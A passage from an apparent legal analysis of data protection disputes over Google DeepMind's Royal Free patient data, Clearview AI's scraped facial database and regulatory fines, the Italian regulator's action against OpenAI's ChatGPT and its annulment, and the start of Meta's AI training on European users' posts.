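Andrew Prismall, who had been treated extensively at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. His first claim relied on the 1998 Act. He dropped it after the Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case about tracking iPhone users, that losing control of personal data through a breach of the Act did not by itself entitle people to damages. He then sued for misuse of private information, a wrong that judges had developed separately from the Act.

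English law has no general class action procedure like the one in Illinois. One person can sue for many others only if they all have "the same interest", and both sides agreed that this required every patient to have a realistic chance of winning. The courts therefore had to consider the weakest claim anyone in the group might have. The Court of Appeal gave the example of a patient who goes to Chase Farm with a suspected broken leg, learns that it is only bruised, takes a painkiller and posts all of this on social media. That patient could not reasonably expect the same facts to stay private, so the whole group's claim failed. The High Court had struck it out in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 11 December 2024.

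Google's lawyers had argued that patients do publicise their treatment, citing a newspaper interview in which Prismall described his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The judges called this "not an attractive" argument, given that Google had used patients' data for its own commercial purposes without their knowledge. The judges' description of Google's purposes is hard to reconcile with the Information Commissioner's view that DeepMind had acted only for the hospital, and no trial tested either account.

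The Court of Appeal stressed that its judgment did not decide whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if they were not out of time. The usual limit is six years, and the data feed had ended in September 2017, so most patients were probably too late by the date of the judgment. 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) concluded that the ruling had probably ended group claims of this kind.

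The High Court judge had rejected Google's argument that direct care covered everything DeepMind did with the records. She found that "some, but by no means all" of the disputed uses were direct care, which was more favourable to the company's reading than the 2017 ruling. The Court of Appeal declined to say where direct care ends, because it could decide the appeal without doing so.

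## Clearview AI's database of scraped faces

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of people from public web pages, computes a template of each face, and sells searches of the collection to police. Unlike Facebook, which made templates only of its own users, Clearview has no relationship with the people in its database. *The New York Times* exposed the practice in January 2020. Clearview argues that anyone may use photographs that are already public, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its use of them. It also argues that European data protection law does not apply to an American company that has no European office and serves foreign police. A British tribunal ruled for Clearview on jurisdiction in 2023, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025.

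### From a web page to a police search

The Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) quotes a description of the system drawn from the evidence of Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire. Programs called crawlers visit web pages and copy every image they find. Clearview's software discards the images without a face and computes a template, a set of numbers, for each face in the rest. The numbers act as coordinates that place similar faces close together, so a search can find them quickly. With each image, Clearview stores the page's address, any text beside the picture and, for social media, the profile's name and description. It also keeps the location if the file still records one, but most websites remove this, and Clearview estimated in 2022 that only 2% of its images had it.

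A customer uploads a photograph of someone. The system computes a template of the face, compares it with the stored ones and returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity, each with a link to its source. A green or amber circle shows how similar the faces are. The officer doing the search has to judge whether the pictures show the same person, and can follow the links to find the person's name, job or friends.

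The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022. National Law Review reported more than 60 billion in an article about a March 2025 settlement. Clearview's customers once included private companies such as the department store Macy's, but in the United States it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. In 2022 it also had customers in Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reported that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the service before publishing a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

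### Photographs that anyone can see

Clearview's crawlers do not get past passwords or privacy settings. The company treats everything else as open to all, much as a search engine does. However, website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. Clearview's general crawler follows these files, but the outside scrapers it uses for particular sites do not.

European law has no general exception for public data. Clearview did not dispute before the British tribunals that its images were personal data, and the First-tier Tribunal held that the templates were biometric data. The GDPR bans the use of biometric data but makes an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception is of limited help to Clearview, because a friend or an employer may have posted the picture, and even people who post their own portraits have published a photograph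 and not a template. The French authority, the CNIL, also reasoned that people who appear in online photographs could not reasonably expect a company to build a police search tool from them, which undermined any reliance on legitimate interests.

Clearview's argument has had more success in the United States. Illinois requires written consent for a scan of someone's face, even if the photograph is already online, but most states have no comparable law. Americans from other states therefore sued for unjust enrichment, an older claim that makes a company give up gains it had no right to. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, called this claim "speculative". Nobody alleged that Clearview had hacked anyone or done anything other than scrape and analyse public photographs to get its data. The judges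 were assessing a settlement and did not rule on the claim, but their comments suggest that Clearview's reading of the law would be hard to defeat in much of the country.

### Face matching as free speech

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in 2020. Clearview defended itself under the First Amendment. American courts often protect gathering information as well as publishing it, because people cannot publish what they may not collect. Clearview argued that it gathers public pictures, forms an opinion about which ones show the same face, and tells its customer, so a law that requires consent for the matching restricts speech. It also argued that the law amounts to a ban, because it cannot ask billions of strangers for consent.

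Judge Pamela Meyerson refused to dismiss the ACLU's case in August 2021. She accepted that speech was involved, but applied the more lenient test that courts use for laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. Such a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, a federal judge in Chicago, reached the same result in February 2022 in a group of class actions. The two rulings are persuasive on the main point, since the Illinois law lets anyone view, copy and publish the photographs and regulates only what companies do with measurements of the faces. Clearview is right that it could never collect all the consents, because of the kind of database it chose to build.

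Neither ruling was final, because each judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and no appeals court has ruled on the question in either case. A similar argument had some success in Canada, where an Alberta judge held in May 2025 that the province's privacy law was unconstitutionally strict about information published on the internet. However, he accepted the regulator's finding that Clearview's own purpose was not reasonable.

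In a May 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and it agreed to let Illinois residents opt out.

### Fines from five European regulators

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to a company with no office in the EU if its use of data relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. The Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities all applied it to Clearview on the monitoring ground. A collection of one person's photographs, with links to the pages they came from, can show where that person has been, with whom and doing what. The four authorities also found that Clearview had no legal basis for using the data. In response to the Dutch decision, Clearview said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision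 "unenforceable".

| Authority or case | Date | Sum | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
| ACLU settlement, Illinois | May 2022 | No damages; limits on customers | Not applicable |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | No; still under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
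| France, for not complying with the 2022 order | April 2023 | €5.2 million | No payment reported |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the breaches continued | No payment reported |
| US class settlement | Approved March 2025, cancelled July 2026 | 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million | No |

### Territorial and material scope

The Information Commissioner found that Clearview had breached nine articles of the GDPR and had failed to carry out an impact assessment. The Commissioner fined the company and served it with an enforcement notice on 18 May 2022. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal in June. It disputed the breaches and also argued that the Commissioner had no power over it, which the tribunal considered first.

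A data protection regulator has power over a company only if the company's use of data falls within both the territorial and the material scope of the law. Territorial scope depends on where the company is established and where the people whose data it uses are located. Material scope depends on the kind of activity. For example, a Londoner's private address book is within the UK GDPR's territorial scope but outside its material scope, because the law does not cover purely personal activities. The EU GDPR also does not apply to data used "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law", and the UK kept an equivalent exclusion when it left the EU.

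The First-tier Tribunal heard the case in November 2022 and took almost a year to decide it. To rule on territorial scope, it first had to define behaviour, which the GDPR does not do. It reasoned that a description of someone's behaviour contains a verb, so smoking, driving and meeting friends count, but height and hair colour do not. Clearview's search results revealed facts of this kind, and its customers used them to find people and predict what they would do. The tribunal concluded that the customers were monitoring behaviour but Clearview was not, because sorting templates by similarity was "an automated, mathematical exercise" that revealed nothing about anybody's conduct. However, the customers could not have done their monitoring without the database, so the tribunal found that Clearview's work was "related to" it and therefore within the GDPR's territorial scope.

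Clearview won on material scope in October 2023. The tribunal accepted Mulcaire's unchallenged evidence that every Clearview customer did law enforcement or national security work outside the UK and the EU. It treated foreign governments' activities as outside the scope of EU law and concluded that Clearview's processing was too, but it barely explained why a private supplier should share its customers' exemption. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* observed at the time that "Clearview is not a foreign government". Clearview's lawyers had mainly argued that the company was outside territorial scope, which the tribunal rejected.

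### The Upper Tribunal reverses

The Commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, supplied the missing reasoning. She argued that when a police force uploads a photograph, the force's work and Clearview's search are "two sides of the same coin". A regulator that restricts the search therefore changes how a foreign state does its policing, which international law discourages. She said the exclusion in the GDPR exists to prevent such "back door" regulation.

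The tribunal rejected the argument on 6 October 2025. It found that the customer and Clearview carry out separate tasks one after the other, like the parties to any electronic transaction. Clearview had also collected and sorted the photographs long before any officer uploaded one, and Proops did not persuade the judges that only the moment of the search mattered. They read the exclusion as dealing only with the division of powers between the EU and its member states, as the campaign group Privacy International did, but thought the outcome would be the same under the Commissioner's broader reading. Under either reading, Clearview needed a rule of international law that protected it, and nobody had shown the judges one that covers an independent company selling services to a state.

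Clearview might have had a better claim to protection as an agent of its customers, but Proops did not argue that it was one. Her argument on territorial scope had relied on the company's independence, because she said Clearview did not know or control what the police did with the results. That independence is difficult to reconcile with a claim that Clearview's work becomes part of a police investigation.

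On territorial scope, the Upper Tribunal agreed with the lower tribunal that Clearview was covered, but went further by holding that monitoring does not require a person to watch anyone. A hotel that records its lobby is monitoring its guests even if nobody views the recording, because the recording is kept in case somebody needs it. Similarly, automatically collecting and sorting people's data can be monitoring if someone may later use it to profile them.

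| Question | First-tier Tribunal, October 2023 | Upper Tribunal, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can building and sorting the database be monitoring in itself? | No | Yes |
| Does the law cover a company whose customers do the monitoring? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Clearview within territorial scope? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Clearview within material scope? | No | Yes |
| Did the Commissioner have power to act? | No | Yes |

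The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and how much it should pay, although Biometric Update reported that they had reinstated the fine. Clearview called the Commissioner's appeal "completely unprincipled".

### Before the Court of Appeal

Clearview got permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal (discussed in Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*). The court heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. According to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (2026), the six barristers, three for each side, were all from the same chambers.

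Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, set out the three grounds of appeal using Privacy International's written argument, because Clearview's was not available. Clearview argues that it does not monitor behaviour itself, that its work is not "related to" its customers' monitoring, and that, even if the work is related, the law does not cover it when it forms part of a service to foreign states. According to Privacy International, Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities, so it would lose the whole appeal if the court found that it was doing the monitoring.

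The finding that Clearview itself monitors people is therefore more damaging to the company, but also easier to attack. The hotel-camera test, read literally, might cover an ordinary search engine that collects pages about named people, since someone could later use them to build a profile. The finding about customers is narrower and probably harder to attack. Clearview designed the service for investigators and sells it to them, and both tribunals agreed that the connection was close enough.

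Clearview's products may also make its position harder to defend. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. If Clearview sold such a tool, it could hardly claim that it only compares faces. The tool is unlikely to affect the present appeal, because the First-tier Tribunal judged the service as it stood when the Commissioner acted in 2022.

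### Paying victims in shares

Clearview did not have the money to pay the claims in the American class actions, which covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Settlement talks failed for that reason in 2022, and the mediator, a retired judge, later attested that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the two sides agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, to be paid out if the company went public, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or, by the end of September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The class's lawyers estimated that Clearview was worth $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

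The settlement did not require Clearview to change its business. All eight original class representatives refused to sign, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose lawyers represented two objectors, complained that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they had sued over. A bipartisan coalition of states also objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). The states wanted an order against the practice, or at least a way for everyone in the country to opt out.

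Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit vacated her approval on 13 July 2026 because of how the class would divide the money. Each Illinois resident in the class would get ten shares of the fund, Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians five each, and everyone else one. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share, and the judges said that without separate representation a court could not tell whether the ratios were fair. They did not object to payment in equity or to the absence of an order against Clearview, and thought that a trial could have exhausted the company's assets before it paid anything. The case has gone back to Judge Coleman, and the parties may agree on a similar deal.

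The objectors' complaint is still reasonable, because if the class owns part of Clearview, its members gain when the company sells more searches of their faces. But the realistic alternative was a bankrupt company with many creditors, and a bankruptcy court might have sold the database.

### A ruling against a company that stays away

The four EU authorities have fined Clearview €95.7 million, not counting the further Dutch penalties, which is nearly half of what the class's lawyers thought the company was worth. Clearview probably could not pay the fines, and nobody has found a way to make it pay. A European regulator can seize assets in its own country, but Clearview has no known assets there, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. Vlačihová wrote in *60 miliard tváří* that this test of European enforcement was going badly.

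Some regulators and campaigners have therefore pursued the people who run the company. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could restrict where the managers travel without removing any faces from the database.

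The rulings have more effect on customers inside Europe. British organisations ran 721 searches in a trial of the service between June 2019 and March 2020. Clearview later told the First-tier Tribunal that it no longer had any customers in the UK or the EU. The tribunal noted that the Commissioner could act against a British police force that used the service unlawfully. Europeans are therefore fairly well protected from their own police using Clearview, but not from police in Brazil or the United States using it.

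Clearview has changed its product in the United States, where courts can enforce their orders against it. After the ACLU settlement, the company blocked searches of photographs whose data placed them in Illinois. It also stopped computing face templates from pages whose web addresses included words such as "Chicago". These measures were incomplete because few of its images record a location, and they could easily miss a Chicagoan's picture on a website hosted elsewhere. When other states later passed privacy laws requiring an opt-out, Clearview either extended its opt-out to them or stopped doing business there.

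Clearview's British appeal suggests that it sees some foreign orders as a threat. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, the company told the Court of Appeal that an order to delete data could end its business. A face template does not show where someone lives, so Clearview may be unable to remove British residents without deleting a much larger part of the database. Police forces might also hesitate to buy from a supplier that was openly defying a British court.

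## OpenAI, ChatGPT and the Italian data protection authority

OpenAI, like Clearview, was an American company with no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had trained the chatbot's models mostly on public web pages, which contain personal data about many people who have never used the product. In OpenAI's reading, the GDPR did not apply to this training when it took place, and legitimate interests justified it once the GDPR did apply. The Italian regulator fined the company €15 million in November 2024, partly because OpenAI could not show that it had chosen any legal basis by the launch. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because it found that the case belonged in Ireland. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

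### The block of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including 440 in Italy. After press reports about the bug, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT there, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online marketing.

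The order addressed much more than the bug. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali later set out its concerns in *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, known as Decision 755. The regulator believed that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also sometimes produced false information about people, and nothing stopped children from signing up.

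On 11 April the Garante suspended the block, subject to nine conditions. Most of them required OpenAI to explain its training to the public and to let people object to it, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Another required OpenAI to delete any reference to a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data and to rely instead on consent or legitimate interests, whichever it chose.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions due by the end of that month. It had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis, published a notice about training, and given Europeans a form for objecting or asking for deletion. New users had to enter a date of birth. Children under 13 could not open an account, and teenagers had to confirm that a parent agreed. OpenAI later hired the company Yoti to check the ages of Italian users using a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

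The last condition was a public information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. On 15 May OpenAI bought space in two newspapers, and one of them ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. OpenAI had not cleared any of this with the Garante, which objected three days later. OpenAI offered to do more and called the episode a misunderstanding. It said that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and no marketing department.

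Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argued in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. He is right about at least one of them. From launch, users could keep their conversations out of training by writing to customer support, but OpenAI confirmed to the Garante that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to object until the authority intervened.

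### None chosen, or none possible

More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI told the Garante that it filtered out sites that mainly collect personal information, but could not exclude all personal data, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to answer questions.

OpenAI had to be able to prove that it had chosen its legal basis in time. It gave the Garante an impact assessment, first drafted on 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and an undated assessment of legitimate interests. OpenAI later said it had finished the first draft of the second document on the same day. It described the February draft as covering training on users' conversations and did not mention web pages.

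OpenAI argued that the law had not yet required such an assessment. It said the GDPR did not apply to it before the launch because it had no EU office, offered Europeans nothing and did not monitor them. According to the company, it had released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect feedback, with no plan for a large consumer service, and the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. OpenAI and its outside lawyers started work on the assessment on 11 January 2023, and on 14 March the company added a reference to legitimate interests to its privacy policy. At a hearing in April 2024, it also said that the privacy notice in force at the launch had already named legitimate interests as the basis for improving the service.

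The Garante accepted part of OpenAI's argument. It applied the GDPR only from 30 November 2022, and so did not penalise the earlier training in the United States. But it rejected the claim that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had discovered the product. The test is whether the company intended to offer a service to people in the EU, and the Garante inferred that intention from the fact that ChatGPT was online, free and easy to use. It also cited the lawyers' work in January, but that is poor evidence of what OpenAI intended in November, and citing it counts a company's compliance work against it. OpenAI also reasonably pointed out that the interface was only in English. Still, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March 2023, so on either view the GDPR applied within a few months of the launch, and perhaps within days.

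The Garante therefore found that OpenAI could not demonstrate that it had identified a legal basis by the launch, but did not rule out that one could exist. It treated whether legitimate interests can support training as a question about a continuing practice, and referred it to the Irish regulator. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, draws the same distinction. Summaries of the case often omit it, including that of Christakis, who wrote that OpenAI had trained without an adequate legal basis. The conditions of April 2023 also fit the narrower finding, since the Garante would hardly have invited OpenAI to choose legitimate interests if it had thought that basis impossible.

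If no legal basis could exist for training on personal data, OpenAI and its competitors would have had to stop. If OpenAI had only failed to choose a basis in time, it could continue, and another developer could avoid the same violation by completing its assessment before launch. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete any data or models.

Choosing a legal basis late has practical consequences. People can object to a use based on legitimate interests only if they know about it, and OpenAI had told non-users nothing. A company that assesses its interests after a successful launch also has a strong reason to find that they outweigh everyone else's. However, the finding that OpenAI chose late rests on documents, and the Garante's reasoning has a gap. It answered OpenAI's argument about the March 2023 privacy policy, which it considered late and unclear, but did not discuss in its findings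 the wording that OpenAI said was already there at launch.

### Notices, children and the wrong regulator

The Garante examined the privacy policy as it stood on 30 March 2023. The policy was only in English, and the sign-up page placed the link where people could not read it before entering their data. The policy listed purposes such as improving the services and "to conduct research". Few users would have guessed from these that their conversations could be used to train a model. The policy did not mention people whose data came from the web.

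OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and articles since 2016, including descriptions of how it trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on public internet data. A pop-up had also warned users from the first day that trainers might review their conversations. The Garante thought an ordinary person was unlikely to look up technical papers to find out what was happening to their data. It added that this argument was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it had been a specialist research organisation surprised by its own success. This is probably the strongest finding in the decision, because it depends on the text of a public document and not on OpenAI's internal decisions.

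OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18, but the company did not check either until April 2023. It argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, that it did not aim the service at children, and that it filtered harmful content for everyone. In its finding on age checks, the Garante reasoned from OpenAI's own legal basis, which was a contract with each user to provide the service. Under OpenAI's terms, a contract with a teenager needed a parent's permission, so without any check the company could not show that those contracts were valid. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent because OpenAI had not relied on consent.

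OpenAI reported the data breach to the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, and emailed the affected users. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Irish authority would tell the others. But the subsidiary did not exist until the next day, and a company with no EU establishment must notify the authority of each country whose residents are affected. The Garante treated OpenAI's failure to notify it as a minor violation, since the data breach involved few Italians and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly.

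### The fine

The Garante adopted Decision 755 on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. The fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and more than a third of it was over the information campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign in all the main Italian media.

| Charge | Breach complete, according to the Garante | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified for training | 30 November 2022 | €9 million, together with the next two |
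| Inadequate information to users and others | 30 November 2022 | Included above |
| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | Included above |
| Data breach not notified to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Information campaign not carried out as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |
| False information about people | Still continuing | Sent to Ireland |
| Whether legitimate interests can justify training | Still continuing | Sent to Ireland |

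OpenAI argued that it had acted neither intentionally nor negligently. The EU's Court of Justice had held in December 2023 that a regulator must establish one or the other before imposing a fine. But the court also held that a regulator can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not the company knew it was breaking the GDPR. A mistaken reading of the law is therefore a weak defence in Europe, much as Judge Donato thought it was in Facebook's case. The Garante found serious negligence, reasoning that a company must comply before it uses people's data, not once its product becomes popular. It considered it beyond dispute that the GDPR had applied since the launch, so it did not ask whether a careful lawyer could have shared OpenAI's view.

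Italian law let OpenAI close the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but the company went to court instead. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did. The appeal had automatically suspended the order for a new campaign.

### The first of ten grounds

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that uses personal data across several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. This regulator, called the lead authority, makes the decisions and must cooperate with the other authorities concerned. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country's regulator can act against it on its own territory.

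OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. An establishment has to be a real and lasting operation, so forming a company does not by itself create one. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had been investigating for almost a year and had opened formal proceedings twenty days earlier, on 26 January. It issued its decision almost nine months after the recognition.

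The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled Decision 755 in full on 18 March 2026. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that only the Irish authority could decide the case, and so did not rule on the other nine. Those concerned, among other things, the date from which the GDPR applied, every violation the Garante had found and the size of the fine.

The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company sets up in the EU. Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the breaches that were complete before February 2024. The opinion does say that questions about a change of authority "mainly" concern continuing infringements,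 but the judge read "mainly" as a remark about which cases are most common, not as a limit.

Her second reason was that a court has to know which authority is competent before it examines the case. If competence depended on whether each breach had ended, the court would first have to analyse the breaches. The Garante's approach illustrates the difficulty. It treated OpenAI's failure to choose a legal basis as complete on launch day, but the adequacy of that basis as a continuing question, so two regulators would have judged the same training.

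The Garante also argued that the law in force when a breach occurs should govern it. The judge replied that the law was the same but the facts had changed, because OpenAI now had an establishment. Other European authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. The exceptions that let a national authority act alone, such as those for urgent provisional measures or a case that affects only one country, did not apply. The judge accepted that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully, and she split the costs because the questions were new. OpenAI had not challenged the March 2023 block in this appeal, so the ruling did not affect it.

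WSGR, the American law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that its client had won a "landmark" case. It did not mention that the court had decided only which regulator had jurisdiction.

### Choosing a regulator afterwards

Critics of the judgment object that it may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at the launch. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, argue that the Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the conduct took place. In their view, the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could hear it. They think that whether a breach had ended should decide who can act. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the judgment, if DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised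 a month before the first fine, every pending case would fall.

In another report on the article, PPC Land described how a company could exploit this. It would launch without an EU office, put up with any emergency orders, and then, before any authority reached a final decision, open a genuine subsidiary in the country whose regulator it preferred. Large American technology companies usually choose Ireland. Critics such as the privacy group noyb accuse the Irish regulator of failing to enforce the GDPR against these companies, and claim that it has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has issued.

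The law firm Advant Nctm takes a calmer view in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026). The firm presumes that the Irish authority will deal with the alleged breaches, so the case file "merely changes hands". But it agrees that the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, has become a "strategic lever" for AI companies.

The wording of the EDPB's opinion supports the law firm's theory. It provides for the new lead authority to continue a pending case, which makes sense only if that authority can decide it. OpenAI also told the Rome court that only Ireland could rule on these breaches, so it would have trouble denying that in Dublin. But the opinion is not binding law, and the theory is untested. The theory is weakest for the information campaign, because Ireland would have to punish OpenAI for disobeying an Italian order.

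The fear that companies will choose their regulator after the fact is justified, within limits. A company needs a real establishment, not just a registered address, and OpenAI waited almost eleven months between forming its subsidiary and getting it recognised. A national authority also keeps its case if it finishes first. OpenAI said it had been preparing the Irish company before the bug occurred, and the judge made no finding that it had set up in Ireland to escape Italy. Under the ruling, however, a company still benefits from prolonging an investigation. This matters most for new products, which regulators need time to understand. Christakis and Monga think the question should go to the EU's Court of Justice.

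### What remains

The Garante's findings no longer have legal force, but no court has examined whether they were correct. A single judge at first instance issued the judgment. After the full reasoning came out on 28 May 2026, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The Garante has removed Decision 755 from its website and says in a notice that the removal is temporary (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali).

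The Irish authority has had the Garante's two questions since the end of 2024. As of June 2026, no European regulator other than the Garante had issued a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Canadian regulators, applying their own law, found in May 2026 that OpenAI had from the start collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

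## Meta's training on European users' posts

Meta relied on legitimate interests, the same legal basis as OpenAI, to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Unlike OpenAI, it told its regulator before it began. It then waited eleven months, changed its safeguards, and started training in May 2025, days after a German court refused to stop it. No regulator or court appears to have rejected Meta's reading of the law since then. But the German judges reviewed the case only quickly, and part of their reasoning is hard to reconcile with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

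### The plan and the pause

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language model on public content shared by adults. It would not ask for consent, but users could object through a form. Meta emailed users about a change to its privacy policy and planned to start on 26 June. It argued that its AI would work better for Europeans if it learned from their languages, cultures and history.

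The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven member states on 6 June and asked for an urgent procedure. It argued that the new policy also covered non-public data and that people had no effective way to get their data deleted. Meta then specified that it would use only public content. Pesch (2025), a German law professor, writes in the critique *AI hot mess* that Meta had hidden the objection form so well that media outlets published instructions for finding it.

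Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the request of the Data Protection Commission (DPC). The British regulator, the ICO, had made the same request, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Silicon Republic reported that Meta called the delay a "step backwards for European innovation". The campaign group noyb claimed that the DPC had first approved the plan and changed its mind when other authorities objected. But the DPC wrote in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) that it had itself identified problems after reviewing Meta's first letters.

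### The legitimate interests test, applied to training

The DPC then requested an opinion from the EDPB, which issued it in December 2024. The EDPB accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests to train a model, and left national authorities to decide whether a particular developer meets the three conditions.

A legitimate purpose is the easiest condition to meet, though the EDPB expects a developer to describe the type of model and its likely functions even at an early stage. Necessity is harder to show. A developer is not allowed to use personal data if a model trained without it would achieve the purpose just as effectively. Regulators should also look at how much data the developer uses. Removing identifying details can help a developer meet the necessity condition, even if the data is not fully anonymous.

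On the balance of interests, the EDPB warned that people do not necessarily expect a use of their data just because a privacy policy mentions it. It also cited a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the data use and its effect on them.

As a safeguard, a company might replace names and email addresses with invented ones, or wait between collecting the data and training on it so that people can object. The GDPR already lets people object, but only on grounds relating to their own situation, and a company with compelling reasons can refuse. The EDPB does not count measures the law already requires as safeguards, so an objection form helps the company only if it goes further, for example by letting anyone opt out before training without giving a reason.

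The EDPB did not analyse sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, and this was the most important gap for Meta. It did cite a Court of Justice ruling on datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. Under that ruling, if a company collects the two together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. Any large collection of Facebook posts contains many sensitive items.

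Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* had argued that developers had trained existing models without an adequate legal basis. The EDPB's opinion neither adopted that view nor cleared any existing model. Lawyers at Bird & Bird welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests could apply, but had hoped for more practical solutions (Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues (2024), in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*).

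The opinion also gave developers a reason to settle these questions before training. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the model still contains personal data and the developer relies on legitimate interests to run it, the original breach also counts against the developer in the legitimate interests assessment. A developer can avoid this by showing that the model is anonymous, which requires evidence that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant.

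### What Meta changed

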